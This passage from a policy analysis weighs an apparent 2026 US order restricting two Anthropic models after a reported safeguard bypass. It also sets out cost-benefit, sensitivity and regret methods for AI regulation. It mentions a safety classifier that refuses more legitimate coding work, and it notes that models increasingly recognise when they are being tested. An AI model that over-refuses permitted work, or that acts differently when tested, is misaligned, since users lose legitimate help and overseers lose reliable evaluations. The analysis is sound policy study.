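Anthropic and the government used the time to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, government testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

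The 99% figure is a measured improvement, but it applies to one technique that exposed only what other models could also do, so the repair removes very little risk. Anthropic might have made the repair without an order, since Amazon had already reported the problem. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused, the order probably caused the repair, or at least hastened it. But Anthropic says it resisted because the behaviour was harmless, in which case repairing it did little to reduce risk.

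The agreements that ended the dispute could matter more. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models (DW). Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Catching one serious bypass before a release could outweigh everything else in the calculation. But some of this was going to happen anyway, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, they had already tested Fable before its launch, and an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models.

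Anthropic and partners including Amazon also began writing a common scale for rating bypasses. In Anthropic's published early draft, a bypass gets one of five ratings, from zero to critical, based on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools is rated zero without further scoring. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the bypass that led to the order would have been rated zero.

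A scale like this would give officials a basis for deciding when to act, which they lacked in June. Its weakness, shared by any post-AI baseline, is that the same bypass gets a lower rating as other models improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A model that found it in 2021 would have been dangerous, but one that finds it today gets a zero because every scanner can find it too.

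### The trusted-partner version

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the letter of 26 June, which lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named entities and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick could change the list at any time. It contained roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026). Fable stayed under the original order, so the more dangerous model came back first. This sequence is reasonable if the main concern was who had access, but makes little sense if it was a bypass of Fable's safeguards.

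| Term | Full order, 12–26 June | Trusted-partner version, 26–30 June | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk (R) | No public estimate | The same | Unknown |
| Models' share of the risk (a) | Near zero for the reported bypass, no estimate for hidden bypasses or diversion | The same | Inferred for the bypass, otherwise unknown |
| Coverage (c) | Nearly all use of both models | All use of Fable, and use of Mythos outside the list | Measured |
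| Leakage rate (L) | No count of attackers who switched | The same | Unknown |
| Relative danger (m) | About 0.4 for Mythos, above 1 for Fable if its safeguards stopped most attacks | The same | Inferred |
| Lost safety work (S) | All Glasswing partners and Anthropic's foreign staff | Mostly partners left off the list, many of them abroad | Groups affected known, lost work unknown |
| Safety work gained (T) | New classifier and agreements with the government | No separate gain visible | Measured for one technique, unknown for overall risk |

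For Mythos, the narrower version looks clearly better. Anthropic had never offered the model to the public, so the remaining danger was that an approved organisation would misuse it or give someone else access. A shorter list reduces that danger. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance per year of giving an adversary access (an invented figure), the yearly chance of at least one doing so would be about 18% with 200 organisations and 10% with 100. The full order reduced that chance to zero for two weeks, but only by taking the model away from every defender.

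The government could have taken an even narrower measure by cutting off suspect organisations one at a time while Mythos stayed online for the others. Some weeks before the order, it had asked Anthropic to cut off one global telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly did so. This approach would have required officials to know which organisations to suspect, and cutting off everyone is safer when nobody knows. But two weeks after the order, the government was able to name about 100 organisations it trusted, which suggests that a list could have been ready sooner.

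The narrower version did nothing for Fable's users and little for allied defenders. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that controls on who may use a model also shift responsibility from governments to firms, which in effect decide who gets access. In this case, though, the government still decided which organisations were on the list. The narrower version lasted only four days before the whole order ended, so this comparison is based on the two versions' designs, not on separate results.

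### What would settle the net effect

The order stopped attackers and defenders from using the models on nearly the same days, so its length hardly affects whether it helped or harmed on balance. Leaving aside lasting changes, it reduced risk if an average day of access was worth more to attackers than to defenders, after allowing for the attackers' substitutes. Fable had strong safeguards and many comparable models were on sale, so the direct reduction in risk was probably small. For Mythos, the answer depends on how likely diversion was, and the government has the best evidence on that. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked Commerce for the factual basis of its finding on military intelligence and for its technical evaluation (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). Those would be the two most useful documents for judging whether the order was justified.

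Anthropic's own records would help with a. The company required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, so it could have counted how many people tried the bypass between 9 and 12 June and what they got from it. The last of that data expired around 12 July unless the company kept it longer. A regulator that issues an emergency order should require the company to preserve these records on the first day.

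To estimate leakage, researchers would need to know whether users whom Anthropic had flagged for suspicious security requests moved to other providers after 12 June, and whether use of GLM-5.2 for such work rose above its earlier trend. Companies could share the totals without naming anyone. The data would not include attackers who ran an open model on their own machines, so the estimate would be a lower limit.

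The trusted-partner list offers the best chance of measuring how much defensive work was lost. Some Glasswing partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while others had to wait. Researchers could compare how many serious flaws each group found and repaired before, during and after the gap. The government did not choose the list at random, and it favoured American organisations that defend critical infrastructure, so the comparison would be weak unless the two groups showed similar trends before June. The effect of a few days' difference in access may also be too small to detect in repair data. Foreign partners waited longer, so any effect on their work would be easier to detect.

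To test the safeguards, government testers could run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful and harmless requests, including bypasses that neither was trained to stop. If the new classifier blocked only Amazon's technique and close variants of it, the lasting gain would be small and would have to be weighed against the extra refusals of legitimate work.

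## Deciding when the effect cannot be measured well

Better records would fill only some of the gaps in the evaluation of the June order. Even an analyst with full access to Anthropic's and the government's files could not observe the attacks that would have happened if the models had stayed online. Officials considering a new restriction know even less, because they have to decide before it has produced any data.

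### What the accounting leaves out

We cannot observe a catastrophe that a rule prevented, and years without one are weak evidence that the rule works. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and a rule halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95% with the rule and 90% without it, so ten such years should barely change anyone's opinion of the rule. They also don't show that the danger was small. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before the one that destroyed it. At the 95% confidence level, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

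The terms of the formula also affect one another. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* recommends simulating a policy before adopting it, to find responses nobody anticipated. This is sensible, but we don't know how strongly companies would respond, so the simulation would still depend on assumptions about that. The formula also omits a rule's effect on later rules, which may matter more than the rule's direct effect.

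Much of the data comes from companies with a stake in the answer. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. Even a company that wants to report honestly may have poor records. According to Gan, Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

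Academic research is not fully independent either. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Hiscott acknowledges that the comparison with tobacco companies is limited, because some AI executives publicise the dangers of their own products. But doing so could also serve their interests by persuading regulators to rely on them, so the bias can make a risk look too large as well as too small.

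Finally, knowing how much a rule changes the risk is not enough to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The rule in the opening example lowers a 1% risk to 0.93%, which most people would still find intolerable if the harm were human extinction.

### Break-even analysis

When regulators can't estimate a rule's benefit, they can ask how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this approach, called break-even analysis, for agencies that can quantify only part of what matters. The required reduction in the probability of harm is the rule's cost divided by the loss the harm would cause.

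US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, according to Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The table applies that value to a rule costing $10 billion a year.

| Harm | Loss | Yearly risk reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| An epidemic that kills 100,000 people | $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| An epidemic that kills 10 million | $100 trillion | 0.01 points |
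| The death of all 340 million Americans | $3,400 trillion | 0.0003 points |

The test in the first row is hard to pass. The median expert forecasts described earlier put the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths between 0.3% and 1.5%. If such an epidemic killed only slightly more than 100,000 people, the rule would have to remove most of the risk to break even at 1.5%, and could not break even at 0.3%.

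Almost any rule would meet the standard in the last row, including two rules with opposite aims. When the possible harm is extinction, cost rarely determines whether a rule is worthwhile, and the important question is whether it reduces risk at all. In the opening example, the rule removes 0.07 points of risk, but if displaced activity is twice as dangerous as the original, it adds 0.05 points instead. If those are the only two possibilities, the reduction has to be at least 42% likely for the rule to lower risk on average.

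Some critics want analysts to count the deaths caused by a rule's cost, since poorer people tend to die younger. *Important question*, from CEI, a think tank that opposes much regulation, assumes one death for every $75 million in costs. A $1 billion rule would then cause about 13 deaths, which CEI's example weighs against 50 lives saved five years later. The rule passes that test but would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, which would require it to save 100 people at $10 million a life.

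### Which term flips the sign

Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see which could reverse the conclusion. The next table does this for the opening example. Its last column gives values from the cases discussed earlier, some of which rest on invented inputs.

| Term | Value used | The rule raises risk if it is | Values from earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk (R) | 1% | below 0.42% | 0.3–1.5% for a large epidemic |
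| Activity's share (a) | 0.4 | below 0.17 | 0.10–0.86 for AI's help in biology |
| Coverage (c) | 0.75 | below 0.31 | 0.06–0.30 for a compute cap |
| Leakage rate (L) | 0.5 | above 0.69 | 0.2–0.4 for chips |
| Relative danger (m) | 1.2 | above 1.67 | 0.4–6 for a move to open-weight models |
| Lost safety work (S) | 0.05 points | above 0.12 points | 0.01–0.40 points |

These values come from different kinds of rules, so an analyst can't combine them into one answer. But for every term except leakage, some of the values would make the example rule harmful.

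Changing one term at a time can also make a rule look safer than it is. If only leakage rises, from 0.5 to 0.6, the rule still removes 0.034 points of risk. If only lost safety work rises, from 0.05 to 0.085 points, the rule removes 0.035. If both rise, the benefit disappears. A rival that speeds up could easily cause both, so analysts should also test combined changes in terms that are likely to move together.

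Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on the most disputed number. In Gan's model of a single developer, extra safety computing can come from customers or from capability research, and the better source is the same whether the risk at full speed is 75% or 5%. People who disagree completely about the danger could therefore still agree on where the computing should come from.

### Choosing the smallest worst mistake

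If nobody can defend a probability for each possible future, officials can compare regrets. An option's regret is the extra risk it leaves compared with the best option for the future that occurs. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. In this invented example, the regrets are in brackets.

| Option | Risk if rivals also slow down | Risk if activity moves to careless rivals | Largest regret |
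|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.00% (0.40) | 1.00% (0) | 0.40 points |
| Strict rule | 0.60% (0) | 1.30% (0.30) | 0.30 points |
| Moderate rule | 0.75% (0.15) | 1.10% (0.10) | 0.15 points |

The moderate rule wins even though it is not the best option in either future. Someone willing to assign probabilities to the two futures might choose differently. On average, the moderate rule is best only if the chance that rivals slow down is between about 29% and 57%. Below that range, having no rule is better, and above it, the strict rule is better.

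Minimax regret is also easy to manipulate by changing the list of futures. Suppose someone adds a third future in which the risk is 5% without a rule, 3% with the moderate rule and 1% with the strict one. The strict rule now has the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely the new future is. Officials should therefore have to justify each future on the list.

Gan uses minimax regret to choose a fixed division of a developer's computing power that has to work under 13 assumptions about safety research. In ten of them, the chosen division leaves at most 0.15 percentage points more risk than a fully informed regulator could achieve with the same kind of rule. In the other three, safety research also makes models more capable, and this extra risk, the regret, reaches 5.9 points. Knowing in advance whether safety research has that side effect would reduce the worst regret to zero, while knowing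 whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. Gan assumes this knowledge is free and certain, which it would not be, but the result is still a good reason to measure the side effect first.

### The value of waiting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped shape, describes an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

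The regret example shows the loss from each choice. Suppose the two original futures are equally likely, the risk is spread evenly over five years, and officials will know after one year which future they are in.

| Plan | Average risk over five years |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 1.00% |
| Moderate rule, never revised | 0.925% |
| Wait a year, then choose the best option | 0.84% |
| Moderate rule for a year, then choose the best option | 0.825% |

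Adopting a rule and revising it is slightly better than waiting, and waiting is better than adopting a rule that nobody will ever revise. The first option's advantage over waiting is probably larger in practice, because waiting doesn't always produce evidence. Nobody can observe how much activity a rule displaces until some government tries it. If officials learned nothing during the year of waiting and then adopted the moderate rule permanently, the risk would be 0.94%.

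All this depends on whether governments revise their rules. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that early design choices are hard to reverse. Only 27 bills became federal law in the United States in 2023, so counting on Congress to correct a mistake within a year would be optimistic.

### Tracing a proposal through several futures

Some proposals help in one future and do harm in another. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh examines proposals under four scenarios. In one, the United States and China agree to slow down. In another, the US government backs a race to build a lead of at least a year, then uses that lead for alignment research. The other two are races between companies, and in one of them the leading company worries about alignment.

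Chip export controls look useful in the government-backed race because they deny China computing power. If an agreement is possible, they look harmful because they encourage smuggling, and hidden chips make an agreement harder to verify. Data centres that can resist foreign spies would prevent the theft of models, but could also let a company or government make rapid progress in secret. Marsh is more confident about a register of AI chips and a joint congressional committee on advanced AI, because they seem to do little harm in any of the four scenarios.

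This method is good at exposing hidden assumptions, but the verdicts are still Marsh's judgement. All four scenarios assume that AI able to match or surpass people is coming fairly soon. Someone who expects slower progress would want a fifth, in which a register or a committee might not be worth its cost.

### How much evidence to demand

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argues that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. It says a major law may do more harm than good if legislators don't clearly understand the risk it addresses. The paper calls for research on the marginal risk of AI for each type of harm, followed by a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a demonstrated capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will arrive could still agree in advance on what to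 do if it does.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. It favours harms that are easy to measure, that have happened before and that companies choose to disclose, so a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect other harms. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also find the proposed research milestones too vague. One is a classification of AI risks. Such a classification arguably existed already, but anyone who wanted delay could keep claiming that the work was unfinished. They add that five of the paper's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the paper's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

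The best defence of the 2024 paper is that its high standard applies only to highly committal policy. It supports more transparency and reporting of harmful incidents, and suggests a register of capable models. The later California report also accepts modelling and prediction as evidence, so legislators need not wait for a disaster. Some people do hold the stronger position that Casper and colleagues attack. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, would allow new rules only once we understand the marginal risks of AI compared with existing computer systems.

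The strongest point in the reply from Casper and colleagues is that there are two kinds of regulation. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to document their tests, while substantive rules limit what they may do with their systems. In the food industry, requiring nutrition labels is a process rule and banning an ingredient is a substantive one. Poor understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because without them the missing evidence may never appear. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that governments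 set up reporting that produces evidence.

Casper and colleagues' argument is persuasive for reporting duties, but pauses and compute caps are substantive rules. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone such rules. Neither side specifies how much evidence would be enough.

Among the fifteen measures, risk assessments and incident reports would improve estimates of R and a, and records of computing use would help estimate c. None of the fifteen directly tracks activity that moves elsewhere or safety research that a rule prevents. A regulator who wants to know whether a restriction is backfiring would have to collect that information separately.

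### Rules that depend less on the unknowns

A regulator can pilot part of a rule on a small scale. Marsh suggests fitting a few small data centres with equipment that lets them run approved models but not train new ones. Such a trial would reveal technical faults and costs, but pilots reveal much less about competition. If a regulator randomly chose two of five leading developers for a deployment lag, there would be ten possible pairs, so the chosen two would have a one in ten chance of making the slowest progress even if the lag had no effect. The other three would also respond to their rivals' delay, so their progress would not show what happens without a rule.

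An expiry date makes lawmakers reconsider a restriction with better information, and limits the damage if a definition becomes outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind R1. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the $100 million threshold would clearly have needed revision. An agency could update such a threshold faster than a legislature, but with less democratic control. If a pause has an expiry date, there is a risk that progress will jump suddenly when it ends, as described earlier, so the law should also govern how development restarts.

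**Triggers.** A conditional rule, or "if-then commitment", takes effect only when a specified event happens. Transformer, an AI newsletter, notes that the blueprint in the 2024 paper closely resembles such commitments. Their main advantage is that nobody has to predict when the event will happen. Experts forecast the virology result about five years too late, but a rule triggered by that result would still have taken effect on time. However, a trigger needs a reliable test, and *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A company close to the threshold also has a reason to interpret the results in its own favour, so someone outside the company should decide whether the condition has been met.

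Defences that limit the damage from AI avoid some of these problems. Installing software updates or screening DNA orders reduces harm whichever model an attacker uses, so a shift from one AI developer to another doesn't weaken these defences. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest lead in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive advantage. Such defences protect much less against a loss of control over very capable AI.

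### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) turns this preference for flexible measures into a general strategy. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They would require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help companies protect their models from theft. The strategy is "radical" in that governments should spend almost any amount on it, because AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did and a competent agency takes years to build.

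The costs so far are small. CAISI, the US testing centre, has an operating budget of $15 million, and IFP estimates it needs at least $84 million a year. The additional $69 million would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by 0.007 percentage points, about a fortieth of the lowest forecast used above. The burden on companies could also be light. According to Winter and Bullock, a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Gathering the information would take longer than sending the email, but the rule would still burden companies far less than a compute cap.

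One objection is that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected officials to prevent this. They also leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them to punish opponents. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of such abuse.

Waiting can also remove options, which is a more serious weakness. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and a pause agreed after the most dangerous systems exist achieves less than one agreed before. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 are right, an agency that takes years to build will be ready too late. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers appear. The strategy therefore needs triggers for action, or officials could go on preparing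 after the time to act has passed.

Winter and Bullock also argue that their proposals are more politically realistic than a treaty banning frontier development or a moratorium on building data centres. That argument is weaker in December than it was in April, because legislators have since introduced the Sanders–Casar ban and SB 27. Neither has become law, though, and people who want a ban could still support capacity-building in the meantime, because a ban would also need inspectors.

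### Weak rules as precedents

A law may do little by itself but change the chance of a stronger one. Suppose a weak law removes 0.01 percentage points of risk, and a strong law would remove 0.3. If the weak law makes the strong one five percentage points more likely, its indirect benefit is 0.015 points, more than its direct benefit. If it makes the strong law five points less likely, it raises risk overall.

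We don't know which of these happens more often. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* cites a 1983 review of experiments on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to grant a larger one. The results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about legislatures, since the experiments were on individuals. Historical cases aren't much better evidence, because a change in public opinion could produce both the weak law and the strong one.

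Other indirect benefits are more predictable. Whistleblower protection and published tests can expose dangerous behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that incentives for good safety practice can also establish a standard of "reasonable care", which regulators could later use in negligence law. These benefits don't depend on weak rules changing public support for regulation. But campaigning for a weak law takes time that advocates could spend on a strong one, which matters most to people who think little time remains.

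Weak rules can also make people think a risk is under control when it isn't. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that audits and documents may have this effect, and that the companies best at compliance may also be best at managing appearances. A law that makes companies follow their own published safety policies could lead them to publish policies with weaker commitments.

Customers may use AI models more because they trust a safety test, and the harm from that extra use can outweigh the harm the test prevents. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous and a required test removes 3 of them. If customers then use the approved models 43% more, the 7 remaining dangerous models do about as much harm as the original 10 did. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing an estimate of how many dangerous models the test misses whenever it announces which models passed.
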